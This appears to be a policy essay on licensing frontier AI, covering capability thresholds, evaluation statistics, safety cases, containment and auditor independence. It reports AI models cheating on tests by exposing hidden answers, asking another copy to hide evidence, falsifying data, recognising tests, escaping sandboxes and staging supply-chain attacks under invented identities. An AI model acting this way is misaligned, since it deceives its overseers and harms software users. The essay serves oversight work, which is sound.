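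In either case, somebody needs the power to change the threshold quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes compute limits for an international pause, recommends that an expert panel revise them regularly. It notes that the European Commission can already change its threshold without the full Parliament's approval. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, according to the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). If Congress took two years and efficiency improved sixfold annually, the threshold would be out of date by a factor of 36.

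Compute is still a useful first screen, because a developer knows how much it will use before the model exists. Ansari would keep it for that purpose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) similarly proposes using compute only to set a minimum level of control, and using tests of dangerous abilities to decide which models count as frontier.

### Cost and revenue

CSIS found that American state bills often combine a compute threshold with one for training cost or company revenue. A revenue threshold spares universities and small firms, which might struggle to pay for compliance, and officials can check revenue in a company's accounts.

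Revenue has little to do with danger. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it had sold anything, and an established company could stay under a revenue threshold by moving the work to a subsidiary, unless the law counted affiliates together. Training cost is more relevant, but the cost of reaching a given capability falls as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. A company that owns its chips can also dispute how to price their use. Both measures are better suited to deciding which companies can afford to comply with a duty than to deciding which models to examine.

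### Company capability levels

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which new duties begin. Nine of the twelve company safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) included such thresholds. The most common thresholds cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. In biology and chemistry, High means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the whole production process without human intervention.

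OpenAI's policy also sets requirements at different stages. A model rated High needs security during development and strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, so only the Critical level addresses the full danger of internal use.

Anthropic's older levels made a similar division. CBRN-3 covered significant help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. CBRN-4 covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic's current levels deal only with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. CB-1 is therefore roughly comparable to OpenAI's High, and CB-2 to Critical, although a model could reach one company's level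 without reaching the other's.

Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave the companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry relax its standards together. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 avoids that problem because the tools that existed then can't change. The scores rate what the policies promise, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

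California's S.B. 53 lets developers set their own thresholds but requires them to describe how they define and assess them. The EU's stricter code of practice requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

### A number for capability

A legislature might prefer a numerical threshold to a word like "meaningful". One candidate is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and got three very different results (METR, 2026).

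The trouble was cheating. METR detected it more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In some attempts, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Suppose a law required a review of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Above 40 hours? |
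|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The same runs would exempt the model or send it to review depending on how the evaluator scores cheating, which the statute might never mention. METR normally counts cheating as failure because it doesn't show that the model can do the task, but it doesn't show that the model can't do it either. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Someone worried about hacking might even count a clever exploit as a success, because it demonstrates the ability they were looking for.

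METR's usual method is reasonable for comparing models but awkward as a legal trigger, because a model that cheats more tends to score lower and so avoid review. The law could fix the scoring rule in advance and require testers to close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks. Repeating tasks would take time, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats.

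METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, could not fully automate AI research, and fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This expert judgement is probably a better guide than any single number in the table. But it rests partly on the developer's own data, and a company would find it harder to predict than a 40-hour threshold.

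### When tests cannot rule it out

Companies sometimes treat a threshold as crossed when their tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed it, as several did with biological weapons thresholds in 2025.

A "cannot rule out" rule changes the result in the METR example. With cheating scored as failure, the best estimate is 11.3 hours, far below the line, but the interval extends to 40 hours, so the test barely rules out a crossing, if at all. With cheating treated as missing data, the test clearly does not rule one out. The best estimates led to opposite conclusions depending on the method, but the "cannot rule out" rule would point towards review under all three methods.

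Requiring the developer to rule out a crossing also gives it a reason to test well, because vague or weak tests would count against it. If a regulator had to prove that the model crossed the threshold, the developer would benefit from such tests.

The drawback is that models eventually get nearly everything right on the tests. The results then can't rule out much, and every new model crosses the threshold by default. This is tolerable if crossing only leads to a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for an automatic ban. As long as companies apply the rule to themselves, they also decide what counts as ruling something out.

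### Safety margins

A safety margin sets the trigger below the capability level that people fear. Stelling and colleagues want margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model may improve between tests, and a test may underestimate its abilities.

Suppose again that 40 hours is the dangerous level, and that developers test every 90 days. The time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to METR figures that Tadepalli uses. At that rate it grows by a factor of 1.6 between tests, so the trigger should be no higher than 40 / 1.6, or about 25 hours. In METR's usual scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of the interval was about 3.5 times the best estimate. Also allowing for an error that large lowers the trigger to about 7 hours, which GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached even on METR's lowest estimate.

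The calculation depends on a growth rate averaged across leading models. A single training run, or new tools around an old model, could produce a larger jump. Testing more often would allow a narrower margin. With tests every 30 days, for example, the growth factor between tests is only about 1.2.

A wide margin means more false alarms. These cause fairly little disruption if they trigger a short review but a great deal if they halt all work, so the law could set a low threshold for review and a higher one for stopping work.

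### Automation of AI research

Some researchers fear that AI will improve itself too quickly for any reviewer to keep up. A law could require a review when AI does a certain share of a company's research, but that share is hard to define. Anthropic staff divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the list or the ratings. Other developers report different statistics.

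Even an accurate measure of the share of research tasks AI does might not be enough to tell whether progress will accelerate by itself. In Tadepalli's model, that happens only if AI takes over research tasks quickly and also quickly comes to need less computing power per task. Otherwise, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more work as AI takes over tasks. Using less computing power isn't enough either if AI takes over no new tasks, because the remaining human work limits the pace.

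Each doubling of research effort has to produce more than a doubling on both measures. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the first and 1.07 for the second, but both ranges are wide and include values too low to meet the condition. The acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as its probability. If the model is roughly right, a trigger based on the share of automated tasks would track the condition that is probably easier to meet and miss the one more likely to prevent the acceleration. A reviewer would also need to know how fast the company's running costs were falling.

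Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to each new frontier model, however much research it can do, so no one would need to measure that ability. Some models would therefore wait unnecessarily.

### Reported incidents

An incident trigger doesn't require a forecast, because it applies only after an incident has happened. According to CSIS, New York's frontier AI law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's law and the EU's code set deadlines that depend on severity. A permit law could also require a review before the developer resumes the work.

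S. 2938 shows how difficult it is to define an incident. Its list includes any case in which a system operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which would cover the OpenAI agent that reached the internet without permission in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But it also includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when someone asks for 200. Such a broad definition does little harm in the bill, where it guides what government testers look for, but it would be unusable as a reason to halt work without some test of severity.

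Incident triggers also depend on developers looking for incidents and reporting them. METR was reassured that OpenAI had monitored GPT-5.6 Sol closely inside the company and shared what it found, including an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If every such report stopped work for a month, staff would have a reason to look less carefully. Penalizing concealment more heavily than the incident itself might help. But it wouldn't help if, as METR also worries, future models produce few incidents because they have learned to avoid detection, since the trigger requires a report.

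## What a safety review examines

Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer has to persuade a reviewer that the next step is safe. OpenAI's internal rules and the outside tests of 2026 show roughly what a developer could provide. A full review file would probably have seven parts.

| Part of the file | What the developer submits | What the reviewer tests | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
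| Dangerous capabilities | Results in biology, chemistry, hacking and autonomous work, including failed attempts | The model without its safeguards, on unfamiliar tasks | The model does something the developer said it couldn't |
| Safeguards against misuse | The design of filters and refusals, and the results of attacks on them | The finished product, under attack from experts and other AI models | An attacker gets dangerous help with realistic effort |
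| The model's own tendencies | How often it deceives, cheats or exceeds its permissions | New situations and replays of real work | The rate is above a limit set in advance, or the tests can't show that it is below |
| Containment and monitoring | Network plans, permissions and alert records | Escape attempts and planted misbehaviour | The model finds a way out, or a serious act raises no timely alert |
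| Security of the weights | A list of who can copy them, and how the company encrypts them | Simulated theft by an outsider and by an employee | A tester obtains a usable copy |
| Incident plan | Duties, deadlines and contacts | An unannounced drill | Work continues past the deadline, or records are missing |
| Authority to stop | Who can halt work, and when they have done so | Interviews and past alerts | Nobody on duty can stop a run without asking permission |

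The standards in the last column are stricter than anything a developer now has to meet by law. A reviewer should set the numerical limits for these standards before seeing any results, because afterward it is easy to choose limits that the model already passes.

### The safety case

A developer could pass each item separately and still have an unsafe model, for instance if one weakness defeats two safeguards at once. The file therefore needs an argument that connects its parts, which engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The nuclear industry already uses safety cases.

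A safety case starts with a claim. Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model as a coding agent, and claims that the model will not escape onto the internet unnoticed during the next 90 days. The developer argues that the model rarely tries to escape, that isolation stops most attempts, and that monitoring detects most of the escapes that succeed. As evidence, it submits tests showing that the model tries to escape in one task in 1,000, succeeds in one attempt in 100, and goes unnoticed in one success in 100.

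Multiplying these gives one unnoticed escape in 10 million tasks. If the staff give the model 100,000 tasks a day, they should expect an unnoticed escape about every 100 days. The chance of at least one in the first 90 days is about 59%, so the claim is probably false even if every test result is right.

The argument also depends on assumptions, such as that the safeguards fail independently. If the skill that gets a model past the isolation also gets it past the monitor, the last factor drops out of the calculation, and the developer should expect an unnoticed escape every day. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would overturn the argument. Other defeaters would be that the model behaves better in tests than at work, or that nobody answers alerts at night. The developer should list the defeaters it considered and its answer to each, but much of the reviewer's work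 is looking for ones the developer missed.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes three main arguments. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model wouldn't cause one even if it could. The first argument is probably the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models improve. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. For that risk, OpenAI has to rely on arguments about safeguards and the model's behaviour, which are harder to prove.

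OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is the fullest current statement from a developer. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, which makes AI harder to assess than aircraft or reactors.

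OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. They apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from there to release, though these reviews are internal.

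### Dangerous capabilities and misuse

A capability test should show what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards. Otherwise the tester may be measuring only the safeguards. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, switched off the classifiers when it ran cyber tests in July 2026. Classifiers are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

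The institute's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, used 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, and the model passed 71.4% of the expert ones, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The testers also gave GPT-5.5 a simulated company network, where a complete break-in takes 32 steps, and it completed the break-in in two of ten attempts.

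Two successes in ten attempts show that the model can do the task, but they leave its success rate uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate is 20%, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts a real attacker could make, rather than treat 20% as a low score. The review was not binding, because British law gives the institute no power to hold a model back.

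Reviewers also need to interpret scores of zero carefully. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra against real, current software and hardware, without planting any weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither Astra nor the comparison model solved any at the top "Elite" level. This is useful evidence of a limit, although more attempts or better tools might produce a success.

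For biology and chemistry, a review often measures how much the model helps a person. A reviewer could ask novices to carry out a harmless procedure that needs similar skills to a dangerous one, and compare those who have the model with those who don't. This takes much longer than giving the model a written exam, but a high exam score doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help. Autonomy tests use long tasks in software or AI research, and the reviewer has to decide how to score cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

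Tests of safeguards, by contrast, need all the filters on. The reviewer also has to account for repeated attempts. In OpenAI's hardest jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk the model into giving harmful help, the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series. This standard is sensible because an attacker can ignore the failed attempts and use the one that works.

A high average score can hide the risk from repeated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to misdirect it through instructions hidden in material it reads. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries. That number is only illustrative, because real attempts vary in their chance of success and aren't independent. Gray Swan, an AI security company, gave attackers 15 attempts at each scenario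 and estimated that they would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The model's own tendencies

A model that refuses to help criminals might still do harm on its own initiative. UK AISI tested Astra for this in a simulation where the model had a difficult hacking exercise to solve, had already failed at it, and seemed to have internet access by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't affect real systems.

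Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Some attacks were supply-chain attacks, in which it tried to plant malicious code in software that other people use. It invented identities to deceive the programmers who maintain the software, or made legitimate contributions first to gain their trust.

Adding a clearer ban on internet access to the instructions reduced the failures to 2 runs in 500. This is encouraging because it suggests that Astra usually obeys an explicit rule. But a developer could also cut the measured failure rate thirtyfold by choosing the wording of the test. Reviewers should therefore test several wordings, including the vague ones that busy customers will write.

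OpenAI had tested for similar behaviour. It gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and left a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test system, which they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Someone who saw only this result might have thought OpenAI had fixed the problem, although OpenAI warns that a zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks. UK AISI's 12% result is a good reason to let reviewers design their own tests.

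On 28 September UK AISI reported that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Astra's new rate is more than twice the one in the system card, but a reviewer would need to know whether the prompts or scoring had changed before comparing those two rates. The comparison between the two models is more informative, provided that both were given the same test, and its result is the opposite of OpenAI's.

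OpenAI published the 12% figure on the day it launched Astra, and the 29.2% figure came out 25 days later. Under a permit law, the reviewer would have had to decide whether 12% was acceptable for a model that normally runs with classifiers and monitoring. The answer would depend on how well those safeguards worked.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a reviewer runs a test n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

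(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the reviewer needs about 47,000 runs in total.

The same method gives upper bounds for several of the Astra tests:

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
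|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internet not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 12.0% | 15% |
| UK AISI, internet banned | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Apollo, ordinary prompt | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Apollo, prompt that explains the harm | 0 of 20,000 | 0 | 0.015% |
| OpenAI, replayed staff tasks | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.08% |

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research job and checked whether it falsified data. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were plenty to reveal the problem. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. As models get safer, reviewers need far more runs to find the remaining failures. Even Apollo's 20,000 runs without falsification only show that the rate is below about 1 in 6,700, and only for a prompt that spelled out who would suffer from false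 data.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how much people use the model and how much harm a failure does. At a million tasks a day, that rate means 100 failures a day, which might be tolerable if a failure is an exaggerated progress report but not if it is a break-in.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Thirty thousand runs of one prompt mostly show what the model does with that prompt. In the extreme case, if the outcome depends entirely on the situation, 30,000 clean runs spread over ten situations count as ten observations, and the upper bound is 26%.

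A developer can also undermine the result by repeating the tests until the model passes. If a model's true failure rate equals the upper bound, a batch of tests has a 5% chance of showing no failures. A developer that runs ten batches has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures, which it could submit without mentioning the others. The reviewer should therefore see every run, and a developer that changes the model after a failure should restart the count from zero. Tamper-proof records, which OpenAI's guidelines recommend for investigating incidents, would help enforce these rules.

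### Models that recognise tests

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. Astra often writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo found this in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

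Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other runs are informative, so the upper bound becomes

3 / ((1 − r)·n)

If r is 50.6%, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 61,000 runs without a failure instead of 30,000. That would be feasible. The bigger problem is that r counts only the cases in which the model mentions that it suspects a test, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

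Models may also be most likely to recognise the tests that matter most, since a chance to steal a company's weights looks more suspicious than a request to fix a spreadsheet. If a model recognised every staged opportunity for serious harm, no number of clean runs would show how it would act when the opportunity was real. In the UK AISI simulation, by contrast, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and attacked anyway. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the 12% figure overstates the danger. The institute is running further experiments to find out. But other developers' models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before exceeding their limits, so attacking only when it believes nothing is real would not be much of a safeguard.

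Developers can make tests less obvious by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation as it was, and had Astra produce the next turn. An AI tool imitated the responses of the staff's software. When another model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it wrongly chose the replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of replays, far less often than in Apollo's tests but more often than in the original records (0.76%).

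Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model mentioned a test, the difference was 57%, so models openly recognising tests probably doesn't explain the improvement. A replay contains only situations that have already come up, so it is a poor way to learn what a model would do with a rare opportunity, though it works well for estimating how often the model will overstep on ordinary tasks.

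Reviewers can also count a model's recognition that it is being tested as a failure in itself. OpenAI's guidelines recommend measuring this recognition during training and setting levels at which work must stop, according to The Indian Express. A developer might then train the model not to mention tests, which would improve the measurement even if the model still recognized them. The guidelines partly guard against this by keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automated graders that reward the model.

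The other remedy is to rely less on tests. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could observe how a model behaves when it is used inside the company. A reviewer can also require enough containment and monitoring to limit the damage if the model behaves worse than it did in tests.

### Containment and monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out rules in August for stronger sandboxes (closed environments for running a model's code) and for cutting risky work off from the internet. OpenAI designed the network controls so that a single breach would not let a model out. A developer would submit plans like these, and the reviewer would try to get past the controls. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

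A safety review cannot rely on good plans alone. On 20 September, a month after OpenAI described its new rules, a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to gain limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A reviewer who approved the design in August would have needed to test the actual network again in September.

The reviewer's own laboratory has to meet the same standard. In 10 of 122 runs of cyber tests, UK AISI found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It had given the agents live internet access to make the tests realistic, but hadn't told them clearly how they could use it. Astra's later test used a simulated internet, which was safer, although the model sometimes noticed the inaccuracies. Making a test safer can therefore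 make it easier for a model to recognise.

To test monitoring, the reviewer can plant examples of misbehaviour and measure how many trigger an alert, how quickly they do so, and how often harmless work triggers one. The reviewer should repeat this test for each model, because results for an old model may not apply to a new one. OpenAI found, for example, that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less information than its predecessor's did. Monitoring also takes a lot of computation, by OpenAI's estimate about 20% of the computation being monitored.

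Responding quickly to a problem matters as much as detecting it. OpenAI's August rules set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system picks up a concern. For the most urgent alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so the delay now comes almost entirely from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. Under its September guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, which would shorten the delay.

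### Weights, incidents and the power to stop

If someone steals the weights, nearly everything else in the file stops mattering. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. The reviewer would check how many people and programs can still decrypt a copy, and would hire testers to try to steal one. Internal access deserves particular attention because a model that does the company's programming may have more access than most employees.

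An incident plan sets out who does what after an alert. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants tamper-proof records and wants staff to be able to trace everything a misbehaving model has touched. If the model wrote training data for its successor or graded another model's work, some of its influence would remain after it was switched off. An unannounced drill would show whether staff can trace all this in hours rather than weeks.

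The authority to stop is harder to test, because it depends on whether people are willing to use it. Under the guidelines, several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of training also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may also review decisions.

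Giving several people a veto is better than giving it to one, but the same commercial pressure can affect them all. A reviewer could ask when someone last used a veto and what happened to that person afterwards. The reviewer should also check who receives the alerts. A veto would not have helped OpenAI's managers in July, because they didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

### How the file grows

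A reviewer cannot test a model before it is trained, but the developer can forecast the model's abilities from the planned computation and from smaller versions, and can describe its plans to contain and monitor the training run. The reviewer can test the containment with the strongest existing model, though the new one may be better at escaping. Approval at this stage should therefore cover only part of the run and require the developer to stop at fixed points and test the model. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather evidence about behaviour.

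A bad forecast is hard to prove, so the reviewer would mostly refuse permission because of flawed procedures. Refusal would be justified, for example, if an existing model can break out of the sandbox, or if the plan doesn't include conditions under which the developer would stop.

A reviewer can test the model's abilities and behaviour before internal deployment, because the model already exists. Internal deployment also increases the risk, because staff may connect the model to the internet, their messages and the company's code. OpenAI now requires new models of Astra's class to pass behavioural tests before internal deployment, then restricts their use for an initial period before giving more staff access.

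That trial period can reveal bad behavior that existing tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with a model for long tasks during limited internal use. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. A permit for internal use should similarly allow only limited access at first and lapse if new kinds of failure appear. Existing rules give internal use less attention than release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows Californian and European requirements, covers released models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases where the risk is that the model gets around human oversight.

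A reviewer needs the full misuse results before release because people outside the company are about to get access. By then, the review file should also contain the most evidence from actual use, such as alerts and near misses inside the company. But if a developer starts external testing only when it is ready to launch, the testers may have too little time. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra and covered six test environments.

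The clearest case in 2026 of test results stopping a release was at OpenAI. The company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A reviewer can compare a model with its predecessor without deciding how much deception is acceptable. But a reviewer who used only that standard would have to approve any model slightly better than the last one, however bad the last one was.

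## Who reviews, and how independent they are

OpenAI's own staff ran the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and its own managers decided what to do about the results. A permit law would give at least one of these jobs to someone outside the company. But an outsider can still depend on the company financially. An auditor that owns no shares in a developer might earn a fifth of its income from it, and would then be reluctant to write a report that the developer strongly disliked.

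### What independence consists of

A reviewer's independence depends mostly on who appoints it, who pays it, what it can see, whether it may publish, whether it can block a model, and where its staff will work next.

Developers can have leverage over a reviewer even if they don't pay it. METR takes no payment for assessing the risks of frontier models, but it accepts access and free use of models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that disliked a report could refuse METR access next time.

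Companies also influence what METR publishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' step-by-step reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report, but the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared. In a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, METR asked the company to confirm several assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on, but could not publish the answers at the time, so readers had to trust METR's judgement of them.

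A tester who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, considers a revolving door between reviewers and developers close to unavoidable, since the expertise barely exists outside the leading developers.

The table scores four arrangements from 0 (weak) to 2 (strong), as they stood or as supporters proposed them in late 2026. The scores are rough judgements.

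| | Government tester | Licensed private auditor (IVO) | Embedded evaluator | Auditor the company chooses freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Government: 2 | Company, from a licensed list: 1 | Company, unless a law says otherwise: 0 | Company: 0 |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers: 2 | Company, but not by result: 1 | Depends on the agreement: 1 | Company: 0 |
| What can it see? | What the company offers, plus government secrets: 1 | What the law requires, without the secrets: 1 | Roughly what an employee sees: 2 | What the contract allows: 0 |
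| May it publish? | Yes, apart from secrets: 1 | A redacted report: 1 | Yes, but the company may withhold private details: 1 | If the contract allows: 0 |
| Can it block a model? | Not under current law: 0 | No, but it can alert the government: 1 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Where do its staff go next? | Perhaps to a developer, under public ethics rules: 1 | Perhaps to a client: 0 | Perhaps to the host company: 0 | Perhaps to a client: 0 |

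Adding up the columns would be misleading, because a zero in just one of them can make a review useless. For example, even an honest reviewer will find nothing without access.

Government testers are the most independent in terms of who appoints and pays them. UK AISI published its unflattering results about Astra while OpenAI was selling the model. A firm hoping to renew its contract might have hesitated to do that. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, also has the advantage that its staff already hold security clearances. But the NSA breaks into foreign networks too, so it might want to use the abilities that a safety reviewer should worry about.

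An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private auditor that the government licenses to check developers' safety claims and procedures. The developer chooses and pays its IVO, and the government can withdraw the licence of an IVO that does poor work. According to Sexton, supporters expect private firms to work faster than an agency and to be harder for the White House to control. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require the IVO or anyone else to decide, before release, whether the public should get the model.

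Embedded evaluators have the best access. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them in September 2026, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Some evidence suggests that this access is useful. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Someone who only read the company's documents would probably have missed them.

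However, a company can withdraw a pledge, and an evaluator who shares an office with a team for months may come to want its project to succeed. Psychologists and economists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to be honest. An experiment with factories in India tested whether better incentives can overcome that problem.

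### The Gujarat pollution audits

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict on paper. The state recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

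Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. Factories could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the pollution readings, so some auditors evidently didn't take them all. The regulator mostly filed the reports without using them.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to a two-year treatment, while the other half continued to hire their own auditors.

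The researchers assigned each treatment factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Independent technicians repeated the readings at a random 20% of the sites, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors also learned that their pay would depend on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

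Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention. The treatment cut the share of false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

Average pollution from the treated factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, presumably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations, which it would now hear about.

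The same audit firms often worked for factories in both groups and reported more honestly in the treatment group, so the improvement probably didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The old safeguards hadn't been enough because an honest auditor could still lose the client.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonus helped on its own. Copying only the cheapest part, such as the flat fee, would be risky for a legislature. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

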